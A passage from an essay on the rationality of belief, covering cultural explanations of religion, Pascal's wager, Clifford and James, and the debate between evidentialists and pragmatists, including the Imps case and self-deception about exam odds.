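The speed at which these beliefs change supports the cultural explanation, in which religions change and spread mainly by learning. The Xhosa prophecy combined older ideas about creation with Christian teaching that had arrived only decades earlier, far too recently for genetic evolution to explain the change. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra describe similar changes in Congolese magic. Fighters had charms against machetes, and then a charm against traditional guns that was supposed to work by a movement of the hand. Machine guns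 fired too fast for the hand movement, so the fighters developed a charm against bullets of any speed.

Henrich and the psychologist Ara Norenzayan argue that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing helped large societies grow by making strangers more trustworthy. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that such gods usually appeared only after societies had become large. Critics found that the researchers had treated missing records of moralising gods as evidence that there were none. The researchers retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis that again cast doubt on the theory. Small early societies left few written records, so historians may never know whether these beliefs or large societies came first.

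Each of the three explanations can be right about part of religion. Evolved habits of mind may make gods easy to believe in, while cultural learning determines which gods people believe in and how much they will give up for them. Some of the resulting beliefs may raise fitness. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2015 that women with no religion had 1.7 children on average, compared with 2.7 for Christians and 3.1 for Muslims. Much of this gap reflects differences between countries, including in wealth and education. Even if religion causes part of the gap, a belief can raise fitness today without having evolved for that reason.

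## Can usefulness be a reason to believe something?

Religious belief may comfort people, help them cooperate or lead them to have more children. Someone who accepts this can still wonder whether it gives her any reason to believe in God. Evidentialism is the view that only evidence can be a reason for believing something. Pragmatists about belief think the benefits of holding a belief can also be reasons for holding it.

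### Pascal, Clifford and James

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote the most famous argument for believing something because of its benefits, in notes that his friends published after his death in 1662. His wager runs roughly as follows:

1. Reason can't settle whether God exists, but there is some chance that he does.
2. Everyone has to bet, because living without belief amounts to betting against God.
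3. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness. If he doesn't, they lose something finite at most.
4. Any chance of an infinite gain outweighs a finite loss.
5. It is therefore rational to believe in God.

The infinite reward lets Pascal ignore how small the chance of God's existence is, but it also creates problems. Another possible god might reward only honest doubters, and by the same reasoning doubt would have infinite value too. The philosopher Antony Duff pointed out a further problem in 1986. If someone tosses a coin and becomes a believer only if it lands heads, half of the infinite expected gain is still infinite, so the coin toss is as good as believing outright. Making the reward finite avoids this, but then the size of the chance matters. If heaven is worth a million times what a believer gives up, the bet is worth making only if the chance is above about one in a million,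 and people need evidence to judge that.

Neither objection rules out benefits as reasons for belief. The English mathematician William Clifford did try to rule them out, in an 1877 essay called *The Ethics of Belief*. He imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner has doubts about the ship, but he talks himself out of them by remembering how many voyages it has survived and trusting in Providence. He sincerely believes that the ship is safe, and he collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford thought him guilty of the deaths, and just as guilty if the ship had happened to survive. His argument was this:

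1. Beliefs affect what people do, and other people rely on them, so no belief is purely private.
2. Anyone who believes something without enough evidence weakens his own habit of checking and encourages others to be credulous.
3. A credulous society does itself great harm.
4. It is therefore wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

The premises don't support so strong a conclusion. They show that careless belief tends to do harm, which a pragmatist can count as a practical reason against it, but not that it always does more harm than good. BX, the paralysed musician who believed his partner was still faithful, didn't put other people's lives at risk as the shipowner did. One could also blame the shipowner for sending the ship out without an inspection rather than for his belief. Clifford anticipated this reply and answered that a man who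 has already made up his mind can't investigate fairly.

William James replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896). James was interested in choices between beliefs that are live (both seem possible to the person choosing), forced (there is no way to avoid choosing) and momentous. He argued:

1. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth.
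2. Evidence doesn't determine how much each aim matters. Clifford's caution expresses a fear of being fooled, which is a feeling like any other.
3. Evidence can't settle some live, forced and momentous choices, and James thought that religion was one of them.
4. In such a choice, a person who suspends judgement misses the benefits of a true belief as surely as one who rejects it.
5. She may therefore let her feelings decide.

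The aims of gaining true beliefs and avoiding false ones compete. Suppose a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −w, and having no belief is worth 0. Believing is then better than suspending judgement if one's credence is above w/(1 + w). This threshold is 0.5 if a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, and 0.9 if it is nine times as bad. Clifford and James could therefore agree about the evidence for a claim and still disagree about whether to believe it, because they weigh errors differently.

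An evidentialist can accept that the stakes may affect how much evidence a person needs without themselves being evidence. Skipper, in *Unifying Epistemic and Practical Rationality*, notes that this view is compatible with a separate epistemic kind of rationality. James's conclusion is also limited, since he let people believe beyond the evidence only when it doesn't settle the question, and never against it.

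James's claim that the choice is forced is weaker if belief comes in degrees. A woman with a credence of 0.4 that God exists can go to church, pray and give to charity as if God existed, without rounding her credence up or down. James's argument therefore matters most if some benefits of religion come only with real belief. He thought friendship sometimes works this way, because a person who demands proof that others like him before he is friendly to them will probably never get it.

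### The case for evidentialism

Pascal imagined an unbeliever who agrees with the wager but says he can't make himself believe. Pascal advised him to behave as believers do, by taking holy water and having masses said, until belief came. Kelly accepts that such methods might work, but he doesn't think they show that benefits can make a belief rational.

His argument depends on the difference between what causes a belief and what the belief is based on. Suppose someone tells you that Smith has won the lottery, so you go to his house to congratulate him. You find that he lives in a mansion and has been rich for years. You then learn that he never won the lottery. The lottery story led you to believe that Smith is rich, but you keep the belief when the story turns out to be false, because it is now based on what you saw.

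Kelly applies the same test to an agnostic who follows Pascal's advice. After years of ritual and religious company, she becomes convinced that God exists. Then a tyrant seizes power and starts persecuting believers, so belief no longer benefits her. She won't stop believing when she notices this, which shows that her belief isn't based on its benefits. If the tyrant had seized power while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying, because her efforts were based on the benefits. Kelly concludes that the expected benefits can make it rational to try to acquire a belief but can't make the belief itself rational.

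Benefits can justify a result that a person can bring about only indirectly. A parent can't directly get a child into a good university but can save money and help with schoolwork for years, and the benefits to the child still justify the result. So Kelly doesn't rely on the objection that benefits affect actions directly but beliefs only indirectly.

The same is true of other attitudes. Suppose you meet a dangerous animal that is more likely to attack people who are afraid of it. You would be better off without fear, but that doesn't make the animal any less frightening. Kelly imagines a man whose girlfriend wants him to regret a missed opportunity so that he will take the next one. She will try to make him see what he missed rather than tell him how useful regret would be, because the usefulness of regret isn't something he can regret.

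Kelly admits he has no confident explanation of why beliefs can't be based on their benefits. He suggests that this is part of what makes something a belief rather than an action. He also says his argument doesn't prove evidentialism but leaves pragmatists with the burden of showing that he is wrong.

The philosopher Nishi Shah has offered an explanation. When people ask themselves whether to believe something, the question immediately becomes whether it is true. Someone wondering whether to believe that it will rain looks at the sky or the forecast. Shah's argument, which he published in 2006, is roughly this:

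1. Deciding whether to believe a claim means deciding whether it is true.
2. A reason to believe the claim must be something that could help a person make that decision.
3. Only evidence can help a person decide whether a claim is true.
4. Only evidence can therefore be a reason to believe it.

A pragmatist can reject the argument's opening premise, that we cannot consider whether to believe something without asking whether it is true. Pascal's unbeliever seems to consider whether to believe in God without asking whether God exists. Evidentialists will say that he is considering whether to make himself believe, which is a decision about what to do. The argument is persuasive only to those who already accept that whether to believe and whether to make oneself believe are different questions.

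Selim Berker gives another reason to think that evidence and benefits are different kinds of reason. A diner choosing between two equally good restaurants can go to either. But someone with equally strong evidence that a coin landed heads and that it landed tails may not just choose to believe that it landed heads, and has to suspend judgement. If benefits and evidence were the same kind of reason, we would expect ties to work the same way in both cases. Skipper, who has replied to this argument elsewhere with a colleague, treats it as a serious challenge.

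### The case for pragmatism

Richard Foley, in *The Theory of Epistemic Rationality* (1987), accepts that there is an epistemic standard for belief, but he holds that people have many goals besides accuracy. When a false belief would clearly serve those goals better, holding it can be rational, all things considered. Foley can therefore say that believing the moon is hollow to win the eccentric's fortune is epistemically irrational and that a person should do it anyway.

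Susanna Rinard goes further, arguing in papers published since 2017 that we should assess beliefs the same way we assess everything else. People decide whether to own a dog or live in a city by asking what it would do for them and for others. Nobody thinks a separate, dog-specific kind of rationality might forbid owning a dog that would make everyone happier. Rinard sees no good reason to make an exception for beliefs.

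Her view provides an answer to Kelly. Physical fitness also fails his test, because a fit person doesn't become unfit as soon as fitness stops being useful. People can't become fit at will either. Yet the benefits of being fit are plainly reasons to be fit. If benefits can justify a state that takes months to reach and continues after its benefits end, a pragmatist can argue that they can also justify belief in God.

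Belief differs from fitness in one respect. A man can sensibly say that he is fit because it helps him sleep. But if he says he thinks the moon is hollow because someone will pay him to think so, he hasn't given a reason for thinking it. Evidentialists take this to show that beliefs have a standard of their own, while pragmatists take it to show only that people who ask for reasons usually want to know whether something is true.

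Pragmatists and evidentialists agree on most practical advice. If someone is offered a fortune to believe that the moon is hollow, both can tell her to visit a hypnotist. If a friend offers to show her proof that the moon is solid before the money arrives, both can advise her not to look. They disagree only about whether she should still believe the moon is hollow if she sees the proof and somehow stays convinced. The pragmatist thinks she is believing as she should, while the evidentialist thinks she is irrational but lucky.

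According to the handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1*, some philosophers think there is something a person epistemically ought to believe and something she practically ought to believe, but nothing she ought to believe all things considered. Skipper reports that others compare epistemic rules with the rules of chess, which give a player no reason to obey them unless she has some reason to play chess. He thinks we can still sensibly ask what we "just plain should" believe, as we ask what we should do.

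### Is epistemic rationality a way of getting what one wants?

Instrumentalists about epistemic rationality try to show that we should follow the evidence because doing so is useful. The philosopher W. V. Quine called the study of how we ought to reason a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking". On this view, following the evidence is good advice for anyone who wants the truth, just as using strong materials is good advice for anyone who wants a bridge to stay up.

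Kelly's main objection is that people also have reasons to believe truths that they have no interest in, such as the facts about Hubert Humphrey's siblings, or would rather not know. Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, discusses a version in which Max plans to watch the last episode of his favourite series tonight, but a colleague tells him that a character has died. Believing her will spoil his evening, and he doesn't want to know yet, but he still seems to have an excellent reason to believe that the character is dead.

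#### Separating evidence from reasons

Adam Leite replied to Kelly in 2007 that having evidence for something isn't the same as having a reason to believe it. On Leite's view, Max has evidence of the death, but whether he has a reason to believe it happened depends on his goals. Kelly answered that it would then make sense to say, "I have overwhelming evidence that it's true, but no reason to think it's true", which sounds absurd.

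In *Evidential Support and Instrumental Rationality*, Brössel, Eder and Huber (2014) offer a compromise by comparing evidence with financial reasons. If a lottery ticket is worth more on average than its price, there is a financial reason to buy it, whether or not someone wants money. Similarly, evidence gives anyone who wants the truth about something a reason to believe it, and that reason exists even if Max doesn't want the truth. The sentence about overwhelming evidence sounds absurd because people normally assume that everyone in a conversation wants the truth.

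Brössel and colleagues' account keeps the link between evidence and epistemic rationality, but it gives up some of what Kelly was defending. It implies that a man with strong evidence that his wife is unfaithful would be epistemically rational to believe it, though he may have no actual reason to if he loves her and would be happier not knowing.

#### Finding a goal that everyone has

Other instrumentalists argue that following the evidence always serves some goal. Hilary Kornblith, for example, argues that whatever people want, they need true beliefs to get it. Hannon and Woodard reply in *The Construction of Epistemic Normativity* that many truths have no bearing on anything a person wants. Someone who decides, without counting, that Central Park has 1,765,920 blades of grass has formed a belief badly, but it is hard to see how this would interfere with any of his goals.

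An instrumentalist could say that following the evidence is a good general rule, even if it doesn't help in every case. Hannon and Woodard compare this with telling someone to follow a map that she has good reason to think is wrong about the road ahead, because maps are usually right. Matthew Lockard, another critic, largely sides with Kelly and rejects instrumentalism whether the rules of belief are supposed to serve the goal of truth or whatever goals a person has.

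Michelle Dyke argues that epistemic reasons come from the aims of the groups people belong to, rather than from their individual goals. On her view, Max has a reason to believe his colleague, even though it ruins his evening, because his community wants its members to have accurate beliefs. Hannon and Woodard similarly think that people share rules of belief because this lets them trust what others tell them. If each person could ignore evidence whenever it suited him, nobody could rely on anyone's word.

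These accounts explain why people criticise someone like Max for refusing to believe what he hears better than they explain why he has a reason of his own to believe it when nobody will ever rely on his opinion. A social rule can be useful overall and still be pointless in a particular case, the objection Hannon and Woodard raise against rules for individuals.

#### Accepting the exceptions

Willoughby compares epistemic rationality with health. Being healthy helps with almost anything a person might want to do, so people accept "it's healthy" as a good enough reason to eat vegetables, without checking whether the eater has a use for health. Following the evidence also helps in many ways rather than serving a single goal. It gives people accurate beliefs about things that matter now and things that may matter later, such as Delaware's state drink if it comes up on a quiz show. It also keeps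 them in the habit of thinking well and makes others willing to take them seriously.

He therefore thinks that Max does have goals that his belief would serve. If Max insisted that the character was alive, his colleague would feel awkward or insulted. But Max could avoid this by nodding politely, even if he didn't believe her. His reason to believe also doesn't seem to depend on her feelings, since he would have the same reason if he overheard two strangers discussing the episode on a train.

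In a harder version of the case, Max's only goal in life is to believe that the character survived. Willoughby accepts that this Max has no epistemic reasons at all. Most philosophers are thought to disagree, which he explains as a habit of treating epistemic reasons as universal because they apply to nearly everyone nearly all the time. He thinks this habit misleads people only about cases like this Max, and no such person has ever existed.

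Instrumentalists who give this reply are the most honest about the exception, and they explain why it looks wrong. But like any explanation that dismisses a judgement as a mistake, theirs fails if the judgement is correct. A critic can say that the judgement about the imaginary Max is correct, and that usefulness explains only why people care about evidence, not what makes evidence a reason to believe something.

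#### The problem of circularity

Skipper raises a different problem for instrumentalism. He thinks that whether an action is rational depends on the credences it would be rational to have. His example is Charlie, who has eaten soap many times and hated it but remains sure that the next bar will taste great. If Charlie eats another bar, he is doing what seems best to him, but he is also, in a clear sense, being irrational.

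Suppose that rational credences are those with the highest expected utility. Expected utility must itself be calculated from credences, and if those must be the rational ones, the definition is circular. Rinard has pointed out that such a rule would still forbid some beliefs. For example, nobody could rationally believe that it will rain while also believing that she would be better off without that belief. Skipper agrees that the rule isn't empty but still thinks a circular theory is unacceptable.

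His solution starts from evidential probability, which is how strongly a person's evidence supports a claim. He treats this as a plain fact about the evidence that doesn't depend on what anyone ought to believe. The theory then has two steps:

1. The rational credences are those with the highest expected utility, calculated from the evidential probabilities.
2. The rational action is the one with the highest expected utility, calculated from the rational credences.

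This removes the circularity and keeps the idea that rational action depends on rational belief. But suppose someone offers Charlie $1,000 to be confident that soap tastes great. His confidence will make him eat a bar, but the money will more than make up for the taste. By the first step, his confidence is rational, and by the second, so is eating the soap, which is odd because all his evidence is that he will hate it.

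Skipper considers calculating the best action directly from the evidential probabilities, in which case Charlie should take the money and leave the soap alone. He rejects this because beliefs would no longer guide rational action. He also considers the evidentialist option of matching one's credences to the evidence. This avoids the circle too, but he thinks it makes the usefulness of rational belief a coincidence. An evidentialist can answer that decision theory explains exactly why accurate credences lead to better choices, even if their usefulness isn't what makes them rational.

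### Buying accuracy with a false belief

Some philosophers think that accuracy is the only goal of epistemic rationality. Hilary Greaves's 2013 case Imps is a problem for them. Emily can see one child, and ten others in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten has a 1 − y/2 chance of coming out. Konek and Levinstein calculate that if her credence that each will come out matches this chance, her expected total squared error is 1 + 3y − 1.5y².

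| Credence in the visible child | Chance that each other child comes out | Expected total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

In Hilary Greaves's "Epistemic Decision Theory", Emily sees a child in front of her, while other children in a summerhouse may come out to play. Those children can read her mind. If she is certain that the child in front of her exists, each of them has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there is no child, they will all come out. Measured by squared error, the true belief leaves her with an expected error of at least 1/4 for each child in the summerhouse. The false belief has an error of 1, but it lets her predict the other children perfectly. With more than four children in the summerhouse, she is therefore more accurate overall if she holds the false belief. If rational beliefs were just the ones that bring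 the most accuracy, it would then be rational for her to deny that the child exists.

Konek and Levinstein reply that this confuses the value of a belief with the value of acquiring it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has shopped badly. If the detective then writes down butter, the record is wrong. Actions are good when they make the world match what a person wants, as with the list, but beliefs, like the detective's record, are good when they match the world.

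Suppose Emily has accepted the trade. All eleven children are now outside, and she can tell from what she sees and how the summerhouse children behave. She ought to recognise that a credence of 1 that each child is outside would be more accurate than her own beliefs, so she is epistemically irrational. If she had refused the trade, she would have no such reason to fault her beliefs. Accepting it might still be a sensible action for someone who cares only about accuracy, but so might building a particle accelerator, and nobody is epistemically irrational for failing to build one.

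Carr raises a difficulty for this reply. If Emily came to believe in all eleven children, the ten would no longer be certain to come out, and she would probably be wrong about several of them. The supposedly better beliefs are accurate only as long as she doesn't hold them. Carr argues that it makes little sense to judge a state of mind by how accurate it would be in a situation where nobody is in it. Philosophers can still calculate accuracy this way, but they can't then say that the rules of rational belief are just good ways of reaching it.

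Konek and Levinstein answer that there are right and wrong ways to make beliefs match the world. A man could make sure that his partner likes her birthday present by buying socks and giving her a pill that makes her want them. Paying attention to what she already wants is less reliable, but it is the right way to choose a present. This argument is convincing for presents, but it concedes part of Carr's point, because a rule that sometimes tells people to turn down extra accuracy needs some justification besides accuracy.

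In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) deny that Emily's trade makes her more accurate. Her eleven beliefs also commit her to credences in many other claims. For example, she has to give a credence of 0 to the claim that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not, even though this is true after the trade.

The full count covers all 2,048 combinations of children who might be outside. If Emily is honest, she spreads her credence evenly over the 1,024 combinations that include the visible child, and her total squared error is just under 1. If she makes the trade, she is certain of one combination when a different one is true, and her total is 2. She is then completely wrong about half of all the claims that could be made about which of the eleven children are outside.

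Joyce and Weatherson don't claim to rule out every such trade. If Emily only had to lower a credence from 1/2 to 1/4 to gain knowledge about the others, their proof wouldn't apply, and they suspect that some of these trades would increase accuracy. Their method also gives every combination equal weight, while a person might care about the ten children and not about the thousands of claims that combine them.

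Berker holds the strictest view, that a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs has nothing to do with whether it is justified. Joyce and Weatherson reject this too. They describe a forecaster called Bojan with a credence of 0.4 that it will rain next week and 0.4 that it won't. Changing both to 0.5 would reduce his total squared error from 0.52 to 0.5 whether or not it rains. But one of the two credences would become less accurate, so anyone who never accepts less accuracy in one belief for more in another can't use the lower total error to explain why he should change them.

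### Can a person choose a useful falsehood?

Even if pragmatists are right, people may not be able to act on their advice. In a 2007 essay on doublethink, the word George Orwell invented for believing two contradictory things at once, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nobody can rationally choose to be biased. His argument is roughly this:

1. A false belief helps in some situations and does harm in others.
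2. To know which kind of situation she is in, a person has to know the truth and what would follow from believing otherwise.
3. Once she knows the truth, she can no longer believe the falsehood.
4. If she chooses the falsehood without knowing the truth, she is choosing blindly.

The student who puts off studying for her exam is a good test case. On average, studying gains her 20 if her chance of passing is 0.5 and loses her 10 if it is 0.2, but she will study in the evening only if she thinks the chance is above 0.6. Suppose the two chances are equally likely and a free practice paper will show which is right. The table compares four options.

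| What she does | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Skips the practice paper and convinces herself that her chance is 0.65 | 5 |
| Takes the paper and believes the result | 0 |
| Takes the paper and, if her chance is 0.5, convinces herself that it is 0.65 | 10 |
| Takes the paper and, if her chance is 0.5, arranges to study with a friend | 10 |

Yudkowsky is right that choosing a belief without knowing whether it is true has a drawback, since the student who skips the paper sometimes studies for an exam that she will probably fail. But she knows the odds, so she can tell that optimism is likely to help her. Pascal's unbeliever similarly thinks he knows what belief would bring him, without knowing whether God exists. People can sometimes judge whether a belief is likely to help without knowing whether it is true.

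The student who knows the truth and then convinces herself of something else does better, if that is possible. The researcher Nate Soares argued in a 2014 essay, *Dark Arts of Rationality*, that it sometimes is possible. He described deliberately keeping inconsistent beliefs in separate compartments of his mind. In one compartment he believed that nothing was beyond his grasp, which helped him work on hard problems, though elsewhere he knew that this was false.

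His account shows that someone can find such a practice helpful, but it is one person's self-report. It is also unclear whether the compartment contains a belief. If he can leave it whenever he has to judge his real chances, he may only be supposing that nothing is beyond him, which violates no rule of epistemic rationality. If he can't leave it, he risks using the false belief to plan his finances.

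Other people change their beliefs by forgetting the truth. Mary knew the right date of a meeting when she chose to write the wrong one in her diary, but she had forgotten it by the time it mattered. A hypnotist could likewise make the person who wants to believe that the moon is hollow forget that it isn't. Yudkowsky's third premise is therefore true of ordinary reflection but not of every way of changing a belief.

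The strongest reply to Soares is in the last row of the table, where the student who arranges to study with a friend gains as much as the one who deceives herself. Her belief is also accurate, so she can rely on it for other decisions, such as whether to drop the course. A false belief has an advantage only if no such arrangement is available or if the belief brings something that behaviour can't, such as calm.

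Accurate beliefs discourage some people. A commenter on *Epistemic and Instrumental Tradeoffs* says he recorded predictions about his daily, weekly and yearly goals until he had nearly stopped underestimating how long his business plans would take. After his first son was born, he began to miss his targets, and his forecasts correctly showed that he would probably fail at several important projects. This destroyed his motivation and caused more failures for months. Another commenter argues that people should give up usefulness for accuracy and not the reverse, because nobody can find the shortest route with a wrong map. Others reply that people learn many skills without being able to describe how they work.

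Kelly points out that people can avoid the conflict between accurate and useful beliefs by changing the facts and letting an accurate belief follow. Many people diet and exercise partly because they don't want to believe that they are overweight. Some avoid doing wrong partly because they couldn't live with the knowledge that they had done it. A large American insurance company advertised life insurance for years with the slogan "Peace of Mind". The insurance gave customers good evidence that their families would be all right, so their comforting belief was also true.

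The other honest method, looking further only when the evidence is unwelcome, is weaker because it can't raise a person's average credence. Changing the facts has no such limit, but it works only when the person can change them. The new father could have dropped half of his projects, which would have improved his forecasts for the rest without any self-deception, but BX could do nothing about his partner.
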